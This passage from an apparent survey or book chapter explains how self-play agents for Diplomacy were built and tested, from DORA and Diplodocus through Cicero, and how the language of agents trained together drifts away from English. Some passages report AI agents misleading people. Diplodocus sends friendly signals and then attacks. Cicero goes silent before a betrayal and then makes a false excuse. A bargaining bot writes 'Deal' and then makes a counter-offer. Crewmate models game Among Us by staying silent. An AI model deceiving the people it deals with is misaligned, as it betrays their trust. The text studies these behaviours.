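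This limit is less obvious in Hanabi and Overcooked because much of good play in them follows from facts that both partners can see. Bakhtin and colleagues note that methods without human data had shown some success in simplified settings but had not proved competitive with humans in large collaborative games. In Diplomacy without messages, an agent trained from scratch became superhuman in a two-player version but played poorly with players it had not trained with in the full seven-player game.

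## Diplomacy without messages: the same method in two-player and seven-player games

Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, built the Diplomacy agents that excelled with two players but struggled with seven. They trained both with nearly the same self-play method, on the same map and with the same orders. Both played no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot send each other messages. The comparison is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether the method transfers to games where players need partners.

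### Orders and support

Each of the seven players in Diplomacy controls a European power in the years before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. A power can keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls, and the first to control 18 centres wins. Russia starts with four centres and every other power with three.

Every turn, the players secretly write an order for each of their units and reveal all the orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. According to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), all units are equally strong and only one can occupy a province. If two units try to enter the same province with equal support, neither gets in, and an unsupported attacker cannot push out a unit that holds its position.

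Support breaks these deadlocks. Suppose a German army holds Burgundy and a French army attacks it from Paris. The attack fails because it is one against one. If a second French army in Marseilles supports the move, it is two against one and the German army must retreat. An attack on the supporting unit cancels its support, as *DipLLM* (2025) explains with the same two cities. An Italian army that attacks Marseilles can therefore save Burgundy for Germany, even if it fails to take Marseilles.

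Players can also support each other's units. An English army in Belgium could help France take Burgundy, but England's order has to name the exact move. If England supports the army from Paris and France sends the one from Marseilles, the support is wasted. Without messages, England has to guess which army France will send. Players can still signal through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit that nobody is threatening. Such an order has no effect on the board, but experienced players read it as an offer of an alliance.

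Many games end in a draw, and the researchers usually score these by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of the squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 14.3%.

### Poker's search with human partners in mind

The first strong agents for this game learned from human play. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, a network trained on more than 150,000 human games. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) then combined imitation with the kind of search that had worked in poker.

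The agent SearchBot has a network that imitates players from 46,148 online games. On each turn, the network lists likely orders for all seven players. SearchBot then uses regret matching, a simpler relative of the method that poker programs use, to look for an approximate equilibrium among those orders. It assumes that after the current turn everyone will play as the imitation network predicts.

SearchBot scored 26.6% in 116 anonymous games on the site webDiplomacy and ranked 17th of 901 players. To see how much the search contributed, Gray and colleagues invited the top two players from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play alone against six copies of an agent. The humans averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against SearchBot's imitation network without search, and 5.7% against the full SearchBot. As in six-player poker, the search worked well without a theoretical guarantee, but here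 it relied on human games to determine which orders to consider and to predict what would happen next.

### How DORA learns

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, removed human games from training. Their agent, DORA, starts from random weights and learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero does. The main obstacle is that a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a single turn, and very few of them make sense.

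DORA deals with each turn of a training game in five steps:

1. A proposal network suggests 50 combinations of orders for each player.
2. Regret matching looks for an equilibrium of a small game that lasts one turn, in which each player must pick one of the suggested combinations. A value network estimates how good the resulting positions are for every player.
3. DORA looks for orders that the proposal network missed. It takes a promising combination, picks a random place on the map and gives new random orders to that player's units nearby. Out of 1,000 such variants, it finds the one that does best against the other players' equilibrium orders. If the gain is large enough, DORA adds the variant to the list and solves the small game again.
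4. Each player draws its orders from the equilibrium. About one time in ten, it picks at random from the proposal network's suggestions instead, so that training covers more positions.
5. Both networks learn from the result. The proposal network becomes more likely to suggest the orders that the equilibrium used, and the value network changes its estimate of the position.

The last change follows this rule:

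V(s) ← (1 − α)·V(s) + α·[r + γ·Σ σ(a)·V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the current position, σ(a) is the equilibrium probability of a set of orders a, and s′ is the position those orders lead to. The reward r matters only when the game ends, γ can make later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose the estimate is 15% and the equilibrium leads equally often to positions worth 20% and 30%. With α = 0.1 and no discount, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 15% to the average of 25%, which gives 16%.

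DORA learns from its own estimate of the next position and searches one turn ahead, whereas AlphaZero learns from the final result of each game and searches many moves ahead. Because players give their orders simultaneously, DORA also has to find an equilibrium, as in poker, rather than a single good move as AlphaZero does.

A game against a human shows why the third step matters. An earlier version of the agent, playing France, had an army deep in Austrian territory and rated its position highly. Austria had more than four million possible combinations of orders, and only two would dislodge the army. The agent had considered neither, though human players found them quickly. The final DORA had learned to consider them.

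### France against Austria

The two-player version uses the full map, but only France and Austria play. There is nobody to ally with, so self-play keeps its usual theoretical guarantee. Five leading players of this version, ranked between 1st and 29th on webDiplomacy, accepted an invitation to play DORA. They could practise against it as much as they liked before the official games.

DORA scored 87% over 26 games. Bakhtin and colleagues prefer an adjusted figure of 78%, which removes some of the luck in DORA's random choice of orders from a mix. They compared the orders it drew each turn with the average of all those it might have drawn against the same reply. The adjusted figure has a standard error of 4 points, so it is still far above an even score. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and had an adjusted score of 66% as France, the much harder side.

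A specially trained opponent could still beat DORA easily. Bakhtin and colleagues froze DORA and trained a copy to exploit it, giving the copy access to the original's probabilities for each turn. The copy won 90.5% of the time, or 85.8% when DORA also searched for new orders during play. DORA was therefore far from a true equilibrium, although none of the five humans had a winning record against it. The result resembles the attacks on KataGo, but hidden orders make this kind of exploitation easier, because a player who knows how a fixed opponent behaves can choose the best reply and does not need to be unpredictable.

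### Seven players

Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA from scratch for the full game. They compared agents by placing one copy of one agent among six copies of another, so an agent as good as its opponents should score about 14.3%. They also tested a third agent, which started from networks trained on human games. It learned new values through self-play, but its proposed orders during training always came from the human-trained network.

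| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-started agent | 0.5% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |

Differences in strength cannot explain these results, because a stronger agent should score above 14.3% when it plays with six copies of a weaker one. The human-started agent does this against SearchBot, but each of the two DORA runs scores far below 14.3% among copies of the other. The two runs learned by the same method from different random starting points, so neither can be much stronger than the other. Each is good at playing with its own copies, which play in a way that other agents do not.

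The rules for support make such a split likely, because two powers attacking a third must agree on which unit attacks and which supports, just as drivers must agree on which side of the road to use.

The human-started agent shows that self-play can also produce an excellent player among human-like opponents, provided it starts with a style of play close to theirs. Further self-play moved the agent away from the style of the people it was meant to play with, and its score among six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. In a two-player game, by contrast, one would expect more self-play to help.

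The comparison between two and seven players is not perfectly controlled. Seven-player games take four to five times as long, and finding each equilibrium takes more computing, so the researchers used smaller networks and left out the search for new orders during part of the training. Adding this search late in a similar agent's training raised its score among SearchBots from 3.5% to 8.0%, so more training might also have improved DORA's 11.0%. Too little training is a much less plausible explanation for SearchBot's 1.1% among DORAs, or for the way the two DORA runs failed with each other.

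### Keeping self-play close to human play

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of self-play without this drift. They used human-regularised training, which penalises a player for moving away from a model of how people play. It builds on a search method called piKL, in which each player maximises

u(π) − λ·D(π‖τ)

Here π gives the probability that the player chooses each possible order, u is the player's expected score, and τ gives the probability that a person would choose each order, as estimated by an imitation network. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of π(a)·log[π(a)/τ(a)] over all orders a. It is zero when the player's probabilities match the human model's, and it grows as the player relies more on orders that people rarely give. The number λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

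As the search continues, each order's probability becomes proportional to τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the order's average score. Suppose France can either support England or attack it. People in this position choose support 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time. Support earns an average score of 20%, and attacking earns 25%.

| λ | Probability that France attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 15% |
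| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.0001 | Almost 100% |

France plays like a person and barely responds to the extra five points when λ is large, but it takes the points when λ is small.

The penalty is harsher on orders that people almost never give. At λ = 0.01, an order that people choose once in a million times needs an advantage of about 14 percentage points to become as likely as their usual choice. At λ = 0.1, it would need 138 points, which is more than the whole game is worth. At λ = 0.0001, about a seventh of a point is enough, so an agent with this setting can still play very strange moves if they bring an advantage.

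During search, Diplodocus, the agent that Bakhtin and colleagues built this way, draws each player's λ at random from a range between 0.0001 and 0.1, so the simulated opponents range from players that play almost only for score to near-imitations of people. Diplodocus then chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, so it can prepare for human opponents without having to play like them. On the first turn it uses larger values, which keep its openings varied and closer to human ones. Its two versions are named for their training values, which were 0.0001 and 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low and 0.01 and 0.1 for Diplodocus-High.

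Bakhtin and colleagues also tried the simpler method of training a network to imitate people and then training an agent, BRBot, to beat it. The imitation network blunders more often than people do, so BRBot learned to rely on mistakes that real opponents avoid. Against a mixed group of other programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, BRBot scored 18%, and a retrained DORA scored 13%.

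### A tournament with 62 people

The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six humans. Four agents played 50 games each. The 62 human players ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that every game included an agent but not which player it was. They earned an hourly wage regardless of their results, which reduced the temptation to collude.

| Player | Rank | Average score | Standard error | Games |
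|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 points | 50 |
| Highest-rated human | 2 | 25% | 6 points | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 points | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 points | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 points | 50 |

The ranks cover the 43 participants, human or AI, who played at least five games. They come from a rating that adjusts for the strength of the opponents and the country each player started with.

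Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to establish that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even clearly better than BRBot. Two people had higher averages than either Diplodocus agent, but one played only two games and the other only one. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned. The safe conclusion is that Diplodocus plays at least as well as the experts in this group.

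DORA did better than its rank suggests. Its 13% score is within one standard error of 14.3%, so an agent that had never seen a human game did about as well as an average player in this mixed group. That is still a much weaker result than beating the top players of the two-player version.

### Experts on Diplodocus

Three Diplomacy experts reviewed some of the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each received seven games by each agent, one per country, and no two experts saw the same game. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and all three would most like a version of it as an ally.

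The three experts disagreed sharply about Diplodocus-Low. One called its strength "exceptional" and another called it "very strong". The third called it "very weak" because it kept leaving its own territory for "questionable adventures" that usually failed. The experts read different games, so the third may have been given ones in which the agent played badly. But all three may also have seen the same habit and judged it differently.

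Markus Zijlstra, another expert who played against Diplodocus, describes that habit as one of its strengths. Zijlstra also worked on Cicero, Meta's later agent for Diplomacy with messages. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) quote him as saying that Diplodocus often gave up areas that people consider vital to push into areas that were easier to defend. As England, it once abandoned its whole homeland, which left it unable to build new units, but it later fought its way back and finished in an extremely strong position.

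Diplodocus also played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly with fleets. Fleets do little to defend Germany, so France could have attacked across the border. The plan worked because most human players of France thought a naval Germany was no threat to them and so did not attack. An agent that trains only with copies of itself has no way to learn that people think this way.

Zijlstra now heads for Scandinavia or Iberia sooner when under attack, and found this "generally quite effective". He still avoids the full German opening. He suspects it would raise his average, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in. Dharna and colleagues see a general difference between reinforcement learning, which maximises the average result, and people, who often protect themselves against the worst one. One of the blind reviewers had likewise found Diplodocus-Low too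 willing to risk everything.

The naval opening is less clearly a result of self-play. SearchBot, which had no self-play training, also built two fleets as Germany in a game that three-time world champion Andrew Goff reviewed for Gray and colleagues. Goff called this "hyper-aggressive" but agreed that Scandinavia was worth more than the English centres. This is only one game, but it suggests that imitation and a one-turn search may be enough to produce the opening.

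Diplodocus may not have planned the apparent deceit in Zijlstra's most striking story, because it searches only one turn ahead. Playing Italy, it had taken one of his Austrian home provinces. It then built fleets, which pointed away from a war with him, and repeatedly supported his units when they needed no help. He took this as an offer, started to cooperate and left himself slightly open, and Diplodocus at once launched a crippling attack. A person who did this would probably have planned it. But one blind reviewer noticed that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes undoing its own good signals before they had any effect. Such an agent can signal friendship without deceit, in the sense that cooperation is its best option at the time, and attack when the position changes.

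### Whether DORA plays badly or plays a different game

All three experts thought DORA was weak. One wrote that it "seemed to invite its own demise" by picking fights it should have stayed out of. Another said that it attacked too many players at once and played as if they would not turn against it. The third was appalled that DORA, as France, attacked its only ally, Italy.

Some of these complaints are what one would expect of an agent that trained with copies of itself. As Turkey, DORA repeatedly acted as if Russia would not attack, and the reviewer thought it made no allowance for vindictiveness. It had little chance to learn about vindictiveness in training, because its networks take as input only the current position, the previous one and the most recent orders, so none of the copies could have held a grudge for several years. The same reviewer noticed that DORA tried to support other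 players and that its signals were "pretty good", but that it misjudged what people would do in return.

The strongest evidence for this view is that a lone SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs, even though expert humans could hardly score against six SearchBots. Play that looks foolish among people is therefore very effective when six players share it.

However, one expert saw "easily avoidable blunders" even when DORA was working alone, and these are hard to attribute to unfamiliar partners. The two-player results show that the method can learn excellent tactics, but the seven-player DORA had a smaller network and a harder game to learn. It probably has both poor tactics in places and habits that suit only its copies, with the habits explaining more of its scores against other agents.

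Experts could separate the two by reviewing games among seven DORAs. An attack that provokes a human neighbour into revenge might be sound in those games, because the neighbour would respond as DORA predicts, but leaving a unit with no useful order would be a mistake against any opponents.

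## What happens to language when agents train only with each other

DORA's orders made sense mainly to other copies of DORA, and the same can happen with agents' language. In language drift, trained agents' messages gradually depart from ordinary human language. In the clearest case, agents start with English and keep using English words, but the words lose their meaning. In a milder case, their English stays readable but becomes narrow, as when one of Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers began nearly a third of its turns with the same three words. Agents that start with no language may invent a code. This isn't strictly drift, since they have no human language to depart from, but it shows what reward alone produces.

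### Two states and two signals

The smallest signalling game has two states and two signals. A speaker sees whether a bath is hot or cold and says "hot" or "cold". A listener hears the word and guesses the state. Both score 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let x be the probability that the speaker uses the words as people do, and y the probability that the listener does. The guess is right when both follow human usage or both reverse it, so the average score is

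xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

This equals 1 when x and y are both 1, but also when both are 0 and the agents call every hot bath "cold", so the reward does not distinguish between the two cases.

If x and y are the probabilities that the speaker and the listener follow human usage, a small increase in x changes the score by 2y − 1 times that increase. The speaker therefore gains by following human usage when the listener does so more than half the time, and by reversing it when the listener does so less than half the time. At exactly half, what the speaker says doesn't affect the score. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and agents that start from random play have to escape it before they can learn any code.

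With a human listener, y stays at 1, so the score equals x and only human usage earns the full reward. In self-play, the listener is a copy of the speaker and changes along with it, so nothing keeps y at 1.

Agents that start with good English should therefore keep the words that matter most to their score. Their language begins to drift where changes don't affect the reward. For example, if the speaker occasionally says "lovely" for a hot bath, the listener soon learns what it means, and the score is still 1. Grammar can also disappear without lowering the score.

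### Codes invented from nothing

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues trained two agents that began without any language. One agent, A-Bot, saw an object such as a green dotted square. The other, Q-Bot, could not see it but had to name two of its attributes, such as its colour and style. They exchanged single symbols over two rounds, and both received the same reward. The researchers kept a fifth of the 64 possible objects out of training.

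The agents scored almost perfectly in training, whatever their vocabulary size. When each agent had 64 symbols, A-Bot mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pairs of symbols, such as "14, 31" for a filled red triangle. It had no agreed pair for objects not seen in training, and the success rate on those objects was only 25.6%.

Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to three symbols for Q-Bot and twelve for A-Bot, exactly enough for one symbol per attribute and one per value. The agents still didn't assign the symbols that way, and the meanings of A-Bot's symbols changed from one round to the next. A regular code appeared only after the researchers cut A-Bot's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The symbol 1 then always meant blue when Q-Bot asked about colour. The reward had not changed, so the human-like structure came from these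 restrictions.

Kottur's agents shared a goal, but *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) also tested agents that did not. Pairs of agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each agent had private values for the items. Some pairs could exchange non-binding strings of symbols with no set meaning. Selfish agents, each rewarded for its own share, reached 75% of the highest possible joint score with this channel and 77% without it. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol. Agents rewarded for the joint total instead reached 99% with the channel and 95% without it.

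Cao and colleagues connect the selfish agents' failure to Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk. But the theory allows vague messages when interests partly overlap, as with the mechanic's "small job" and "big job", and the interests of two agents who value different fruit do partly overlap. The failure may therefore have more to do with learning than with what is possible in equilibrium. Cao and colleagues also suspect that the agents failed partly because they had no memory of earlier games and so could not punish a liar. Whatever the cause, these agents did not learn to communicate with each other, let alone with a person, when they were trained as AlphaZero was, from a random start and purely by self-play.

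### English that loses its meaning

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured drift in two networks that translated in sequence, the first from French to English and the second from that English to German. Both had already learned to translate from human examples. The researchers then trained both further, rewarding the first only for how well the second produced the correct German.

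They scored each translation by its overlap with a human one on a scale called BLEU, where higher is better.

| Further training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second network learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, with a reward for the German | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| The same, plus a reward for probable English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| The same, plus a reward for English that fits a picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

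The English score fell by more than half while the German improved, so the networks were still communicating, though no longer in proper English. But the drift helped the German little. Training with the first network frozen still produced about three quarters of the improvement, and rewards that kept the English closer to human usage improved the German further.

The reward for probable English keeps sentences fluent but doesn't preserve their meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of a speaker who wants to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" but says "democracy is a political system". The pictures help because they tie the sentence to something outside the pair of agents.

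### The "secret language" of 2017

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook trained bots to bargain over books, hats and balls. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then were rewarded for the points they won. When both partners learned at the same time, their messages drifted away from human language. Dhruv Batra, one of the team, compared the result to shorthand in which a bot might say "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item, according to The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*.

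In *Deal or no deal*, Facebook's team kept one agent fixed as an imitator of people, so that only the other learned, and made one update on human conversations after every four updates from the reward. This largely preserved the agents' English. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts what people wrote, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and some of that may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. The paper reports that most people who bargained with the bots did not realise they were talking to a machine.

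Lewis and colleagues described both changes when they published the work in June 2017. At the end of July, the press reported them as an emergency shutdown. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of the coverage, including the Sun's question "Are machines taking over?" and an Australian channel's "artificial intelligence emergency". According to Sneha's *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* (2017), Batra replied that the team had reprogrammed the bots to use English, not shut them down. The reports were right that the bots had departed from English but wrong about the team's motive, which was to build bots that people could bargain with.

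### Language models trained together

These older systems were tiny. The part of Facebook's bot that produced dialogue kept track of a conversation with 128 numbers, and it had learned all its English from those few thousand exchanges about hats and balls. A current language model has learned how people use words from a large part of everything they have written, so in the bath game x and y are very close to 1 before self-play begins.

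A model that already writes English can still drift away from it during training. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights to play a version of Among Us, in which crewmates must talk to work out which player is secretly killing them. A penalty discouraged the models from moving away from the original model's text. When the researchers set it too low, every model trained by reinforcement drifted out of English after only a few iterations. The models then produced random fragments of text and stopped improving, so this looks more like a collapse than a useful private code. Sarkar and colleagues reported the drift as an observation and did not measure how far the language moved.

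Their crewmates also learned to send blank lines when it was their turn to speak, which left the killer as the only one talking, and then to vote out whoever had spoken. This strategy won nearly every game in the first round of training. It would fail as soon as the killer learned to keep quiet, or if one crewmate had not learned it.

Joint training seems to cause this, not conversation between machines as such. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compares pairs of people with pairs of language models that had not trained together, in a game of describing things to a partner. It found that people shortened their descriptions and developed wording particular to their partner, while the models did neither.

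There is also some evidence that models from separate training runs can work together. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), players fine-tuned in different runs still met their objectives when paired. The games were small, though, and success at them is weak evidence about whether a person could follow a long negotiation.

The most careful recent measurement of language drift comes from models trained alone. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small models on school mathematics problems, rewarding only the final answer. Each model both writes and reads its own reasoning, so training doesn't penalize changes in wording that suit it as a reader. The researchers measured drift by showing other models the reasoning without the question, a tenth more at a time, and asking them to guess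 the answer it was leading to.

For two of the three models, reasoning learned from reward was harder to follow than reasoning learned by imitating worked solutions. The third showed almost no difference; it could already solve many of the problems and mainly needed to learn to stop after giving its answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes with learning something new. When the two models that drifted were trained in separate runs, the resulting versions also became harder for each other to read, much as separately trained Hanabi agents failed to understand each other's hints. This is early evidence from three models of at most 1.5 billion weights and a single set of problems. Nobody has yet run the same test on large models that train by bargaining with each other.

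### What the remedies cost

Facebook's mixture of self-play and imitation became a standard remedy. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, tested which should come first and found that agents should start by learning from human examples. If agents invent a code for ten things and then learn the human words for four of them, they may already use some of those words for the other six, so two things end up with the same name. Even in the better order, each round of self-play usually made the agents worse at the human language until the next round of imitation restored it.

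Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) report in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that training with these repairs can still collapse late in a long run. An alternative, in which a student repeatedly imitates a teacher that has practised the task, matches human text less well. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

A penalty for drifting from human text is simpler, but someone has to choose its size. Sarkar and colleagues got random fragments when the penalty was too small. If it is too large, the agent can't learn anything people don't already do, which was also the danger with a large λ in Diplomacy. Sullivan and Koller prove that any fixed limit on drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach. They cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese. Its developers found that penalizing the mixing made its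 reasoning more readable but its performance worse.

The proof is less alarming than it sounds because it counts being more reliable than people as drift. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has a divergence of 0.37 from them, and one that is right 99.9999% of the time has a divergence of 1.06, even if both write perfect English. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model with human-like reasoning would have to attach right answers to wrong arguments, so the arguments would no longer mean what they appear to mean. That is a fair point about very hard problems, but it is weaker for negotiations over rice. Lee's translators also did better at their task when the researchers rewarded them for staying close to English.

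Another approach is to freeze the language model. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) had a frozen model propose 20 descriptions of a picture, and used the reward only to learn which one to send. This worked better with human listeners than the other methods they tried, but the speaker could only send descriptions that the frozen model proposed. The Diplomacy agent Cicero also separates choosing a plan from writing messages.

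Sarkar and colleagues ended the rule of silence by freezing one crewmate, which did not follow it. But a frozen listener ties words only to its own understanding of them, and the speaker can learn to exploit its mistakes with new sentences. Facebook's best bargaining bot sometimes opened a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the bot had learned that these openings made its offers more likely to succeed, because in the human conversations they usually came at the end and people rarely haggled further. Its human partners found this frustrating. A person can work out within one conversation that this bot's "deal" is not a deal, but the weights of the frozen partner it trained with never changed, however often the bot tried this.

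## Cicero: negotiating in human language with a separate planner

Meta's agent Cicero avoids language drift because its language model is never trained through self-play. A planner trained partly by self-play decides what Cicero should do on the board, and the separate language model, trained to imitate people, puts the plan into words. Bakhtin and colleagues presented Cicero in 2022 as the first program to reach human-level performance in the version of Diplomacy where players exchange messages.

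### How Cicero writes a message

Suppose Cicero is playing England. It has suggested to France that both send a fleet to the English Channel, so that they block each other from entering. France refuses because it needs its fleet in the Mid-Atlantic to guard against Italy. Cicero now has to decide where to send its own fleet from London and what to write back.

Cicero starts by predicting everyone's orders. An imitation network uses the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations to estimate how likely a person would be to give each set of orders. Cicero keeps 35 candidate sets per player, and a network trained by self-play supplies some that the imitation network might miss.

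The planner then uses piKL, the search method behind Diplodocus, to look for orders that score well and stay close to what people would do. It runs piKL separately for each of the six other players because conversations are private, and a player cannot react to a deal it has not heard about. Cicero combines the six predictions and chooses the orders that do best against them.

Planning helps guard against false messages that can fool a network trained only to imitate human players. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a position in which the imitation network gives England a 94% chance of moving an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to go to Belgium instead, though England never agreed to this. The network now gives Belgium an 85% chance, because in human games such thanks nearly always follow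 a real agreement. The planner also considers how well each move would turn out for England, so the false thanks do not mislead it.

Next, Cicero forms an intent, which is a list of orders for itself and for the player it is writing to. Its own orders are the ones it plans to give this turn. For the recipient, it picks the orders that help Cicero most from those the recipient is fairly likely to give. Here the intent sends England's fleet to the North Sea and France's to the Mid-Atlantic. A language model with 2.7 billion weights takes the intent, the board and the conversation as input and generates the message "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."

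Several filters check the message before it goes out. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, and in the games against people they rejected 53% of candidate messages. Another filter rejects messages that contradict Cicero's plan. A third estimates how each message would change the recipient's orders and, as a result, Cicero's expected score. Without it, Cicero might reveal to a neighbour which province it was about to attack. If eight candidate messages differ enough in estimated value, Cicero drops the worst three and picks from the others at random. It plans again whenever it sends or receives a message.

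### Teaching the language model what a message means

The language model learned from 40,408 human games with dialogue, containing almost 13 million messages. To learn to write messages that express an intent, it needed each message labelled with the sender's intent, but players on the website record only their final orders. Those orders are poor labels because a player may have lied or changed plans after a later message. If a player wrote "I'll support you" and then attacked, labelling the message with the attack would teach the model to promise support when it plans to attack.

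Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained another network to infer the intents, using only turns that looked truthful. They estimated how likely the next turn was to begin with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest estimates. They then gave the network each message with the rest of the conversation cut off and a short exchange added in which both players confirmed their orders. The network therefore predicted what the players would do if the conversation had ended there in agreement. On 194 messages the team had labelled by hand, the predictions contained the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 93% without the truthfulness filter and 77% for the basic method.

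The filter for truthful messages applied to the network that inferred the intents, though accounts of Cicero often say that it learned only from truthful messages. The language model could still learn from a lie, labeled with what the liar had promised to do. This taught it to write messages that match whatever plan it receives. Cicero's honesty about its next move depends on its designers choosing to give the language model the real plan, and the same model could presumably write convincing lies if they gave it a false one.

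### Results against people and other programs

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. Each turn allowed five minutes of negotiation. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. An equal share would have been 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

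The players did not know that Cicero was in their games, and none of their messages during play showed that they suspected it, though one player voiced a suspicion after a game. Bakhtin and colleagues think that Cicero's mistakes were harder to notice partly because turns were short and people make similar mistakes.

To test what the board and the intents contributed, two expert players on the team rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had written them.

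| Language model sees | Message fits the board | Message fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Better messages did not raise Cicero's score against bots. When one Cicero played six agents that imitated people, it scored 32.0% with intents and filters and 35.5% without them. Dropping the filters let it send more messages, and the imitators responded more to how much it wrote than to what it wrote. A more talkative version scored 50.4%. Brown and colleagues trace this to human games, in which long friendly exchanges tend to accompany friendly moves, so a program that imitates people learns to be friendly to anyone who writes a lot. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people would respond to Cicero without intents, since people can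 see that a message makes no sense and choose another ally.

### Which parts came from self-play

Cicero learned to estimate how good a position is through self-play. The training games contained no messages, because simulating every conversation would have taken too much computation. The researchers instead kept the self-play close to a model of how people's orders fit together. In human games, for example, when Germany orders support for a French attack, France often orders that attack, because the two players have agreed on it privately. The model can learn this pattern without reading their messages.

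Self-play improved Cicero's strategy. When Cicero used estimates learned only from human games, its score against the six imitators fell from 32.0% to 25.8%. One copy of this weakened version scored 8.2% against six copies of the full Cicero, well below an equal share of about 14.3%.

Self-play training transferred to the strategic side of a game with talk, as long as it stayed close to human play. But Cicero doesn't test whether self-play would produce a distinctive style of negotiation, because the reward never trained the language model. Self-play could influence the talk only indirectly, by affecting which plan Cicero put into words and which messages it filtered out. Cicero's talkativeness was also mostly a design choice. The top 5% of human players send almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player, so the team added rules that made Cicero write more often than it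 would have through imitation alone.

One habit did emerge from the way the parts worked together. Markus Zijlstra, the Diplomacy expert who worked on Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that it often stopped writing to a player it was about to betray or annoy, because every message it generated was honest about the plan and the filters rejected them all as harmful. On the next turn, it would often apologise and say it had not seen the player's message in time. Cicero had learned this excuse by imitating human players, who tend to write it after a silence. The excuse worked "surprisingly well" unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same person.

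Zijlstra's account does not quite match the filter Brown and colleagues describe, which drops only the worst three of eight messages. Other filters may have rejected the rest, or the separate model that controls whether Cicero replies may have caused some of the silences. Either way, nobody trained Cicero to stop replying and then make excuses, and it learned the excuse from people rather than from self-play.

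### Tactics and persuasion

Cicero's league score reflects the combined effect of its moves and its messages. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure its communication directly. They ran 24 games with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the other seats. The people knew they were playing against a bot. Before each round of negotiation, they entered the orders they planned to give. They also marked their own lies and any incoming messages they thought were lies.

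The researchers trained a program to translate messages into moves, which let them compare what players planned, said and did. They counted a player as persuaded if the player made a move that someone else had suggested and that was not in the player's original plan.

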